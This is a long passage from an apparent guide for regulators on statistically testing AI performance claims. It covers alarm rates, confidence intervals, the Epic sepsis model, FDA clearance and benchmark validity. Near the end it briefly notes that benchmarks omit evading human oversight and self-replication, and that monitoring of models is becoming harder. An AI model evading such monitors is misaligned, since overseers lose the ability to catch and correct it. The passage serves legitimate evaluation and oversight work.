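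Among 10,000 applicants, 100 are forgers, and the feature flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 honest applicants, which is 495 people. It classifies 90 forgers and 9,405 honest applicants correctly, so its accuracy is about 95%, while a program that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. Only 90 of the 585 applicants the feature flags are forgers, about 15%.

In general, if *p* is the prevalence,

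share of alarms that are right = sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

With the same sensitivity and specificity, 67% of alarms would be right if a tenth of applicants were forgers, and 95% if half were. Developers often put equal numbers of positive and negative cases in a test set, because rare cases are slow to collect. This is a sensible way to measure sensitivity and specificity, but a company that tested on 500 forgeries and 500 genuine certificates and then advertised that 95% of its alarms were right would badly mislead an employer who sees one forgery in a hundred.

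The harm from the 495 false alarms depends on how the employer responds to them. An honest applicant loses an afternoon if asked for an original certificate, but loses the job if rejected automatically.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite an app advertised as detecting melanoma with "99.8% accuracy". Across the whole population, a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as high. They also caution against metrics that combine several measures, such as the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct. A combined score does not show which kind of error the system makes. An official can avoid these problems by asking for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, along with the expected prevalence.

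### One try or every try

A developer must also state what a performance claim counts. For example, a tool might check sixteen documents in each visa file and judge 97% of documents correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get every document right in 0.97^16, or 61%, of files. The developer could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy even though the visa office cares about accuracy per file.

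*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this difference in 18 language models. The benchmark has 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They form 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout. Each model tried every question six times. The researchers used those attempts to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row.

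The scoring is strict. A model that fails one of its 24 attempts at a family scores about 33% for that family, because four attempts drawn at random from the six at the question it failed will all be correct only a third of the time.

The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 86% when all sixteen answers had to be right. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points when all sixteen answers had to be right.

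The 86% is well above the 61% that independent errors would give, because errors are concentrated on particular questions. Across the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right only on some attempts. A regulator therefore cannot work out consistency from a one-try score, and if a use depends on consistency, the developer has to measure it. A developer can also exploit the number of attempts behind a score, as a later section explains.

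Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a trial panel got wrong, so these percentages are not everyday failure rates. The gap between the two measures is the more useful finding.

The benchmark also shows why developers must state how they count missing answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of attempts. Its strict score was 63.0% with refusals and cut-off answers counted as failures, and would have been 67.4% with them counted as correct. The developer of a screening tool that returned "unable to process" for some CVs would also need to state how it counted them.

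### How far chance can move a score

The screening company's 95% comes from one set of 1,000 applications, and another set would have given a slightly different figure. The test is meant to estimate the true rate, which is the share of the tool's answers that would be correct if it were run on the whole population the claim covers.

Score each case 1 if the tool is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true rate is *p*, the score on a single case has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and the average over *n* independent cases has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For large *n* the average follows a bell curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. Putting the measured rate *r* in place of the unknown *p* gives the usual 95% confidence interval:

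*r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*).

For 950 matches in 1,000 test cases, the 95% confidence interval is 95% ± 1.4 points, or 93.6% to 96.4%. "95% confidence" means that if many testers each drew a fresh sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

The tool's sensitivity is much less certain, at 60% ± 9.6 points, because only 100 of the 1,000 applicants were suitable. Sensitivity is the company's most important number, so saying that it tested on 1,000 cases overstates the evidence for it.

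The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*, so halving it takes four times as many cases. Measuring a 95% rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 cases, and measuring it to within half a point takes about 7,300.

The simple formula breaks down for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. For a tool that gets 20 out of 20, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as if twenty cases had settled the matter. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, a 2026 paper on planning evaluations, cites evidence that such intervals are unreliable for tests of a few hundred items or fewer. The Wilson interval is a better choice. For *x* successes it is

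(*x* + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + 0.96)) / (*n* + 3.84).

If a system passes 20 out of 20 test cases, the 95% Wilson interval for its pass rate runs from 84% to 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on simulated and real evaluation data and recommends the Wilson interval for pass-or-fail results.

These calculations assume independent random draws from a population much larger than the sample. The company's 1,000 old applications may have come from three clients who happened to agree to share them. The formula would still produce ± 1.4 points, but that interval covers only random sampling error, and the applications would not be a random sample.

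### The rule of three

A developer may report that it found no rare and serious failures in its tests. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and it is easy to calculate how high it could plausibly be.

If a system fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve:

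1. (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).
2. For large *n* this is very close to −ln(0.05)/*n*, where ln is the natural logarithm.
3. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, *p* is about 3/*n*.

By the "rule of three", if a test of *n* cases produces no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits the approximation to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

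A thousand test cases without a failure therefore show a failure rate below 0.3%. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases on average has a 37% chance of passing all of them. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the developer needs about 47,000 cases in total, with no second failure.

The most dangerous uses can require an impractical number of test cases. Wiesbrock discusses a train that may miss a person on the track at most once in 100 million encounters. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 300 million encounters without a miss. Wiesbrock suggests generating many of the cases by simulation. The developer would then also need evidence that the simulation represents real encounters, because the rule applies only to the population the developer sampled, which here is simulated.

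A test with only a few failures also leaves a wide range of plausible failure rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines a published test with 4 failures in 328 prompts, a rate of 1.2%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, so the highest plausible rate is about nine times the lowest.

### What 900 passes in 1,000 can show

Treated as a general rule, the 90% pass mark in China's standard for generative AI means 900 passes in 1,000 test cases. That result does not prove that the true pass rate is at least 90%.

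A system with a true pass rate of 89% passes 890 of 1,000 cases on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or 9.9. It reaches the 900 needed to pass the test about 17% of the time. A system with a true pass rate of exactly 90% passes the test about half the time.

A stricter rule would set the threshold high enough that a system with a true pass rate of 90% or below would rarely reach it. At a true rate of 90%, the number of passes in 1,000 test cases has a mean of 900 and a standard deviation of 9.5. To limit the chance of reaching the threshold by luck to 5%, the threshold must be about 1.645 standard deviations above 900, or 916 passes. A developer with 916 passes has shown a rate of at least 90% with one-sided 95% confidence. The confidence is one-sided because the regulator is only concerned about a true rate that is too low.

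| True rate | Chance of at least 900 passes | Chance of at least 916 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | under 1% |
| 89% | 17% | under 1% |
| 90% | 53% | 5% |
| 91% | 88% | 27% |
| 92% | 99% | 70% |
| 93% | over 99% | 96% |

The stricter rule also rejects 30% of systems with a true rate of 92%, which should pass. Using more test cases reduces both kinds of mistake. With about 1,300 cases, a regulator could limit the chance of an inadequate system passing by luck to 5% and still pass a 92% system four times in five.

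The number of test cases needed depends heavily on how far the system's true performance exceeds the required threshold. *KinyaMed* (2026) calculates the number for a system that must recognise at least 91% of critical cases. The system passes if the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is above 91%, and the test should be large enough for a system that is good enough to pass at least 80% of the time. This takes 145 critical cases if the true rate is 97%, 365 if it is 95%, and 1,535 if it is 93%. A developer who is confident that its system is far above the threshold can use a small test, which gives developers some reason to aim well above it.

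If a new version of the screening tool really found 95% of suitable applicants, the company would need to test it on about 200 suitable applicants to prove the revised claim of 90% sensitivity. If one applicant in ten is suitable, the test would require about 2,000 applications, and two recruiters would have to read them all.

These calculations don't fit the Chinese test exactly. The developer's bank may hold only 2,000 questions, so a sample of 1,000 would be half of it. If a model answered exactly 89% of the bank safely, and gave the same answers each time, it would pass about 9% of the time, not 17%. The sample is therefore a better guide to the whole bank than the table suggests, but a worse guide to real users' questions, because the developer wrote the bank instead of drawing it at random from what users ask.

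### Small groups inside a large average

China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China set a single pass mark, so a model can pass even if it fails completely on one kind of case. If 50 questions in a bank of 2,000 cover a particular risk, failing all 50 lowers the model's score by only 2.5 percentage points. A model could fail every question on three such risks and still score 92.5%.

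Setting a separate pass mark for each risk would solve this only if the test included more questions. A sample of 1,000 would include about 25 questions on such a risk, and 25 safe answers out of 25 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%. Showing that a model handles a single risk safely at least 90% of the time requires 29 questions, all answered safely.

If each of the 31 risk tests has a 5% chance of passing a model that should fail, a model slightly below the mark on all of them will probably pass at least one by chance. The usual remedy, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* applies in its own setting, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. Each risk then requires 62 clean answers, or 1,922 in total.

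The same arithmetic applies to groups of people. Wiesbrock supposes that the train fails to detect people with light skin once in 10 billion encounters and people with dark skin twice in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is about one in 100 million, which is the permitted rate. But people with dark skin face twice the permitted rate and 200 times the risk of people with light skin. Wiesbrock concludes that the developer must prove the required rate separately for each group, which means a full-sized sample from each.

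In the earlier example, the screening tool found 35 of 50 suitable men and 25 of 50 suitable women. The measured gap is 20 points, but with so few people in each group, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1 to 39 points. An official could not tell whether women are at a slight disadvantage or a severe one. The official should ask for more cases, because neither the company nor its critics can settle the question with 100 people.

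Groups defined by more than one characteristic are smaller still. If five of the 50 women were over 55 and the tool found all five, the result would show only that its sensitivity for older women is above about 55%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that keeping gender, ethnicity, age and medical outcome in the right proportions at once requires either a very large dataset or a compromise, which can hide poor results for groups such as Black women. A regulator can at least require developers to report the count behind every percentage, so that readers can see when a figure is based on only five people.

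Even a well-made benchmark can have too few test cases in some areas. Kelly and colleagues had only 18 families of questions on reasoning and language. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 88.9% on them by the strict measure, with an interval from 72% to 100%. Two other models had the same score, so these results give no basis for ranking the three.

### When test cases resemble each other

Developers often create many test cases by varying a few. The screening company might write 40 CVs and produce 25 versions of each by changing names, dates and employers. It could then report 1,000 test cases. But if the tool misreads one CV, it will probably misread several of its versions, so the 1,000 cases contain less information than 1,000 unrelated ones.

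Statisticians correct for this with the design effect. If each cluster holds *m* related cases, and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a cluster (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always agree), then

effective number of cases = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*).

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that with 25 cases per cluster, even a correlation of 0.1 gives a divisor of 3.4. The company's 1,000 CVs then give as much information as about 294 independent ones, and the interval around its 95% result widens from ± 1.4 to ± 2.5 points. Running 30,000 such cases without a failure would show a failure rate below about 3.4 in 10,000, rather than 1 in 10,000.

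*KinyaMed* generates its test items from a small stock of seed phrases, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of seeds than to the number of items. Medical tests have the same problem when several images come from one patient. An official should therefore ask how many separate people, documents or templates the cases came from.

Developers can also build the clustering into the calculation. Kelly and colleagues used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of the same size from the original data, allowing repeats, and records how much the score varies. They drew whole families of questions, so related questions stayed together. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* warns that this method produces intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters. Forty templates may already be too few for the screening company to trust such an interval fully.

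### The case for statistical tests in the AI Act

The AI Act does not require developers to make these calculations, although none of them is new. Its testing rules began as three paragraphs in the proposed Article 9 on risk management. Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, called the article's requirements "fairly vague" and thought they were not very controversial.

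In 2023, Nessler and colleagues objected that the draft demanded a huge volume of documents but set no testable quality requirements. They wanted every conformity assessment to rest on a precise definition of the population, minimum performance requirements and a test on independent random samples. A developer would set the minimum from the risk analysis, by deciding how often a harmful error may occur, and then test against that figure. They considered the draft's phrase "sufficiently representative" meaningless unless the test data were drawn at random, after training, from a defined population.

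They also argued that rules on training data cannot guarantee fairness. Training does not give every example equal influence, so a balanced training set can still produce a biased model. In their view, only a test of the finished model can show whether it treats groups equally.

The proposal came with brief endorsements from two of its reviewers; a third, a professor at a German research centre, remained anonymous. Marco Huber of the Fraunhofer Institute for Manufacturing Engineering and Automation supported testing each application separately, but worried that the Act's broad scope and strict requirements could hinder innovation. Petri Myllymäki of the University of Helsinki welcomed the question of whether the draft was too vague about quality, and feared that poorly written assessment procedures might follow. Neither reviewer discussed how many cases the tests would need or who would pay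 for them.

Nessler and colleagues had an interest in seeing their proposal adopted. Doms worked for TÜV AUSTRIA, a certification company that had developed a catalogue for certifying AI systems together with the other two authors' institutions. The company was already selling certificates, and a law requiring such tests would have brought it business. This is a reason to examine the proposal closely, though its statistics are standard.

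The paper acknowledges some limits. Many applications would need a large number of test cases, and the paper calls this effort inevitable if regulators want high confidence. A random sample of typical prompts cannot predict what a chatbot will do for a user who is deliberately trying to make it misbehave. A system that changes every week would need a new test after each change.

There is a deeper disagreement about who should set the minimum. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the uses the Act covers are too different for uniform thresholds, because each threshold is a judgement about how much harm to accept. They expect the European standard on accuracy, which was still in preparation when they wrote, to regulate the procedure and leave those judgements to developers and, eventually, to enforcement agencies. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai,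 2026) proposes that general standards specify what evidence a developer must produce, and that separate profiles for each sector set thresholds and acceptance criteria.

Regulators can ask for sound testing methods before anyone has agreed on a performance threshold. People will disagree about whether a hospital's tool for screening nurse applicants should find 90% or 98% of the suitable ones. They have much less reason to disagree about whether the company should draw its test cases at random, state how many it used and report an uncertainty interval.

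## Whether a good test result carries over to real use

Even if the screening company draws its test cases at random, uses enough of them and reports the result honestly, the tool could still do badly at a hospital. The recruiters' verdicts may be a poor guide to who makes a good nurse, or the hospital's applicants may differ from those in the test. Hospital staff may use the tool in a way the engineers never tried, and the tool or the applicants may have changed since the test.

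A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures what its developer says it measures, and external validity to the degree that its result holds for other people, places and times. Much of the best evidence on both comes from medicine, because hospitals record what happens to patients and outsiders can check a developer's figures against those records.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to detect it early. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. More than half of US hospitals and health systems used Epic's patient-record software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

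Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, published an outside check of the model. They checked its scores for 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019 against a definition of sepsis close to the one US health agencies use. They left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model's AUC was 0.63.

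The model raised an alert when a patient's score reached 6. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, about 18% of the total, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. In 183 of the stays with alerts, the patient had sepsis and clinicians had been slow to give antibiotics. Staff would therefore have had to respond to alerts for about 38 patients to reach one whose treatment the model might have sped up.

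Singh said that Epic's analysis of its sepsis model wasn't wrong, but that it used a different definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model could do well on that test by raising its score as staff began to act, when they no longer needed the warning.

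Other hospitals got similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies of the model covering eleven sites. All eleven AUCs were below Epic's range.

In November 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four health systems. The new version beat the old one at every site, and this time the developer's figures held up reasonably well.

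| | Epic's reported AUC | AUC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.76–0.83 at three sites | 0.54–0.72 at eleven sites, 0.65 pooled (Patel and colleagues) |
| Version 2 | 0.83–0.86 at three sites | 0.82–0.92 at four health systems (Wong and colleagues) |

The second version still produces many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, depending on the site.

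By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1, four years after it had performed poorly in the independent Michigan study.

### When the test measures something else

The choice of label can change a model's score even when the model and the patients stay the same. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 against three standard definitions of sepsis, using 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, 0.89 under the one most common in clinical research and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance.

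The highest AUC did not come with the most reliable alerts. At thresholds that balanced false alarms against missed cases, about 11% of flagged patients had sepsis by the research definition and about 7% by the quality-reporting definition, which counts fewer than half as many cases. A developer could truthfully report any of these figures, and an official can't interpret them without knowing which definition of sepsis was used.

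The timing of a model's scores also affects its test results. Clinicians often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first such order, the AUC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so part of the model's apparent accuracy came from scores produced after staff had begun to suspect sepsis.

A developer must also choose what to count as one prediction. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, many studies give each patient a single result for the whole stay. But a nurse who sees an alert wants to know whether the patient is about to get worse. Wong and colleagues scored version 2 both ways. At Michigan, the AUC was 0.82 when they counted each stay as one prediction and 0.75 when they checked whether sepsis followed each score within four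 hours.

A test result may not carry over to real use if the labels in the test data come from a convenient record, such as a bill or an old hiring decision, when the claim is about something else. An official should also compare the system's inputs with the decision it is meant to support, to see whether any input already reflects that decision. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, which Wong and colleagues suggest may have contributed to its poor results elsewhere. A hiring tool would have the same flaw if it treated a recruiter's request for references as evidence that an applicant was suitable.

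The screening company's test measures agreement with two recruiters, so the company would need later job records to show that the tool finds good nurses. But those records would cover only the applicants employers hired, and people may disagree about what "suitable" should mean.

### When the users differ

The first version of Epic's sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patel and colleagues list its results at nine hospitals in one network. The AUC was 0.54 and 0.56, little better than chance, in the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 in two others where fewer than 5% did.

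The share of easy cases in the test also affects the score. In the Mass General Brigham study, about two-thirds of visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and almost none of those patients had sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 with them included, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that planned to use the model only on its wards would greatly overestimate its performance if it relied on the higher figure.

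A model that ranks patients well everywhere may still need a different alert threshold in each place. To catch 60% of cases with version 2, Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could set it at 37. At Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%.

A larger test set doesn't show whether a good result will carry over to other hospitals if the extra cases come from the same few hospitals. Patel and colleagues estimated that at least 93% of the variation in results for each of Epic's tools reflected real differences between sites or studies rather than chance.

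Some of Epic's test results carried over to outside studies. Epic reported an AUC of 0.80 for its deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient will need intensive care or die, and outside studies averaged 0.79. For its end-of-life index, Epic reported 0.89, but outside researchers found 0.76. Regulators can't tell in advance which of a developer's results will carry over, so each product needs its own evidence.

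Regulators should watch for a single pooled score with no results by site, or a file that never compares the test population with the intended one. The screening company should say how many employers its 1,000 applications came from, what jobs they were for and how the tool did on each employer's applicants. If none of the employers was a hospital, the test offers little support for selling the tool to hospitals.

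### When the workflow differs

A test on stored records measures how often a system is right, but not how staff will respond to its answers. A Michigan doctor who examined each patient only at the first alert would have had to examine eight patients to find one with sepsis. With version 2, a hospital would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours. Staff who face that many false alarms may stop responding to alerts. Hospitals can mute repeat alerts for eight hours, but Wong and colleagues point out that this reduces the number of alerts without making them more accurate.

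Version 2 also depends on how quickly a hospital does its blood tests. Epic advises ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count, which removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. At Michigan's threshold, version 2 caught 60% of the remaining cases there. If the excluded patients count as missed, it caught about 42% of all Michigan sepsis cases. An alert might have added little for people who were obviously ill on arrival, but a hospital that read "60% sensitivity" would have no reason to suspect the lower figure.

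Testing a system in live use brings a different problem, because its alerts can affect the results. Clinicians in the four health systems could see version 2's alerts, which may have prompted them to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis, so an alert could have made a patient more likely to be counted as having it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, though they found that sepsis rates had not changed after the switch to version 2. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model silently, with its scores hidden from clinicians, but a silent test can't show whether the alerts help anyone. A regulator would ideally see a silent test first and then a study of the system in use.

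A warning sign in the file is a test in which nobody uses the system. The screening company's engineers ran their tool on 1,000 applications with no recruiter involved, so they have no evidence on whether recruiters would look at the rejected applications, or would check a "suitable" verdict less carefully on a busy day. Officials should also check whether the developer removed any cases before calculating the score, and ask what happens to such cases in practice.

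### When the system or the world changes

Version 2 of Epic's model is in a sense a different system at each hospital that trains it on its own patients' data. All four health systems in the 2026 study had done this, and Wong and colleagues could not say how well the model works without local training. Epic's figures from three sites are evidence that the approach can work, but a hospital that trains its own copy has a model nobody has tested and must test it itself.

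Conditions outside the test may stay stable for a while. Dutta and colleagues trained their copy on patients from early 2023, tested it from March to August 2024 and found no week-to-week decline in performance. Less than six months of testing can't rule out a slower decline, or a sudden drop when a new disease appears or doctors change how they treat an existing one.

Officials can spot this risk by comparing dates and version numbers. If the screening company tested version 3.2 but sells version 4.0, its results are for a different product. If the test used job applications from 2021, they were written before ChatGPT existed, and a tool that scores fluent writing highly may now give candidates much more similar scores. A sound file also includes the dates of the test cases and lists the changes that will lead the developer to repeat the test.

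### What the US Food and Drug Administration asks for

The Michigan results led Singh to call for more regulatory oversight of clinical software. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, including many AI systems. Its strictest route, premarket approval, is for devices that pose a substantial risk of illness or injury. A second route, De Novo, is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Most developers use a third, 510(k), and must show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Of the 691 AI devices that the FDA cleared up to July 2023, 668 took the 510(k) route and only three went through premarket approval.

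A 510(k) application does not have to include a prospective study, which follows new patients from the start. The developer can use stored cases or, for some devices, submit no clinical study. The older device that the new one is compared with may also have reached the market without much clinical testing. A developer could therefore show that its product resembles another without either company having shown that its product works well in hospitals.

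The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device, but these summaries often leave out information an outsider would need. Of the summaries for the same 691 devices, more than half gave no sample size and about 95% gave no demographic details of the patients. FDA reviewers may see more in the full application, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a device has only the summary and whatever the developer chooses to add.

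Some developers also test their tools on a separate group of patients. *FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction* reports that the Sepsis ImmunoScore had an AUC of 0.81 in such a test. No patients in the lowest of the tool's four risk groups died in hospital, compared with 18% in the highest. Researchers call this "external validation", but "external" refers to the patients. A developer can run such a test itself, so an official should still ask who did.

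### Missing validation and recalls

If validation before sale prevents failures, devices without it should have more recalls. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined 950 AI devices in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). In total, 60 devices were involved in 182 recall events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events, and 79 took place within a year of the device's clearance.

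A separate 2025 analysis of 903 devices found clinical performance studies for only 55.9% of them. Recalls are rare by comparison, so most devices without a reported study have never been recalled.

Later research found a weaker link. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices, 43 of which companies had recalled by August 2024. At any given time, devices with missing information about clinical studies were 1.39 times as likely to face a recall. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference and don't support the paper's conclusion that missing information went with a higher chance of recall.

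Even the stronger result does not show that missing validation causes recalls. Lee and colleagues relied on public summaries, so some devices in their "no validation" group may have had studies that the summaries left out. The number of recalls also depends on how hard people look for faults and how many units a company sells, since wider use gives more chances to find a fault. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. The researchers adjusted for company type, clearance period and medical specialty, but not for sales or use.

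Some recalls were also for problems that clinical validation would not find. Lee and colleagues counted 14 recalls for physical hazards and 13 for biochemical ones. If devices with a lot of hardware tend both to fail in these ways and to reach the market without clinical studies, devices without studies would be recalled more often even if the studies prevented no recalls.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA require prospective tests, or grant clearances that lapse unless the developer supplies confirming data. Without a clinical study, an official has little basis for judging the performance claim, so the case for such a rule doesn't depend on recalls. If the FDA introduced the rule for one class of device at a time, it could compare recalls before and after and get better evidence on whether the lack of a clinical study contributes to them.

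### Compliance data as a measure of safety

Recall records are one example of a wider problem with data that companies supply to meet a legal duty. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that such data can be accurate without measuring how safe a system is. Their main example is the self-driving car.

California required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report their mileage and their disengagements, the times when the automated system stopped driving or a human took over. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles warned that the reports were not for comparing companies. Suppose one company reports 10 disengagements in 100,000 miles on quiet suburban roads, and another reports 50 over the same distance in a city centre. The first company may still have the worse system, since its roads are easier to drive on. It may also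 have lowered its count by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous.

The federal government collects crash reports instead. Crashes are closer to what the public cares about, but the reports can be incomplete, and several may describe the same crash. They also don't include the number of miles driven, which the company itself knows best. A company with more cars on the road will usually have more crashes, and without mileage its count can't be turned into a rate.

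Studies that divide crashes by miles are more informative. Lin and colleagues cite an early one that compared 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with human driving. The comparison still had to match roads and conditions, and the study was too small to settle how often the rarest outcomes occur. By the rule of three, 7.14 million miles without a death would show only that the rate was below about 42 deaths per 100 million miles. Lin and colleagues say that comparing rare, severe outcomes requires hundreds of millions of miles.

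They propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement that a company or regulator would complete before using such data to compare systems. It would set out:

- the capability in question and the outcome that stands for it
- the number of opportunities for that outcome to occur
- the conditions of use
- how the data came to exist
- what the system is compared with

The paper presents no new data and does not test the contract, but its questions are easy to apply elsewhere. If the screening company reports that only three applicants complained last year, the official should ask how many applicants the tool rejected and how many of those knew a tool had rejected them, since three complaints could easily mean that almost nobody knew.

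### What benchmarks for language models and agents measure

Developers of general-purpose language models often rely on benchmarks, which have the same problems as the sepsis tests and some others. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026), a review of tests for AI agents, reports a study of ten popular benchmarks. Seven had tasks that did not properly test the intended ability, and seven had faults in how they judged success. On one set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%, presumably because the right outcome was often to leave a booking unchanged. A developer could guard against this by running a do-nothing agent on its own benchmark and reporting that score next to the score of the system being tested.

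Benchmarks for customer-service agents often use another language model to play the customer. A study that Caban cites compared such simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulations made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. They were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. An official who sees results from simulated customers should ask whether the developer checked the simulations against real customers, and who those customers were.

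Caban argues that these errors multiply. If a benchmark keeps 70% of its validity when someone writes the tasks, 80% when a model simulates the users and 75% when a grader judges the answers, at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, remains. This is a useful warning that several modest faults can ruin a test, but Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, not a measurement, and could not put a number on the grading stage for any of the benchmarks examined. An official should look for evidence on each stage separately.

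Benchmarks can also miss a risk entirely. Caban reports an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities listed under the EU AI Act. Of the questions relevant to regulation, 61.6% dealt with a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% with how reliably it performs. None dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously, which are central to fears of losing control of AI. Other tests can examine some of these risks. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release to see how easily a monitor could catch them misbehaving. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reports signs that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

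A developer can submit excellent benchmark scores that have no bearing on a risk the regulator is responsible for. An official can find these gaps by listing each regulated risk beside the developer's test for it. If a risk has no test, the developer has no result to carry over to real use for that risk, however well the model scored on everything else.

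## How a developer's choices can bias its own test

A test can measure the right thing and still overstate how well a tool performs. The screening company decides which applications to test on, what to count, when to stop and what to send to the regulator, and each of these choices can raise the score without improving the tool. Rerunning the reported test can expose a made-up result, but it can easily fail to reveal that such choices raised the score.

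### Seven choices

| Choice | What a developer could do | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test set | Use applications from clients whose CVs all follow one tidy template | The test leaves out the layouts the tool misreads |
| Metric | Calculate accuracy and sensitivity, then report the higher | 95% instead of 60% |
| Settings | Give a model five tries at each question and count any correct answer | 99% for a model that is right on 60% of single tries, if its errors are independent |
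| Exclusions | Drop 30 of 1,000 applications as "unreadable", 25 of which the tool got wrong | 97.4% instead of 95% |
| Stopping point | Stop after 500 cases if the score is at least 90%, and otherwise go on to 1,000 | A tool with a true rate of 89% reaches 90% about 31% of the time instead of 17% |
| Version tested | Test the tool with an expensive language model inside, then sell it with a cheaper one | The score belongs to a product nobody can buy |
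| Results reported | Test on five clients' applications and submit the best two results | The regulator never sees the three weaker ones |

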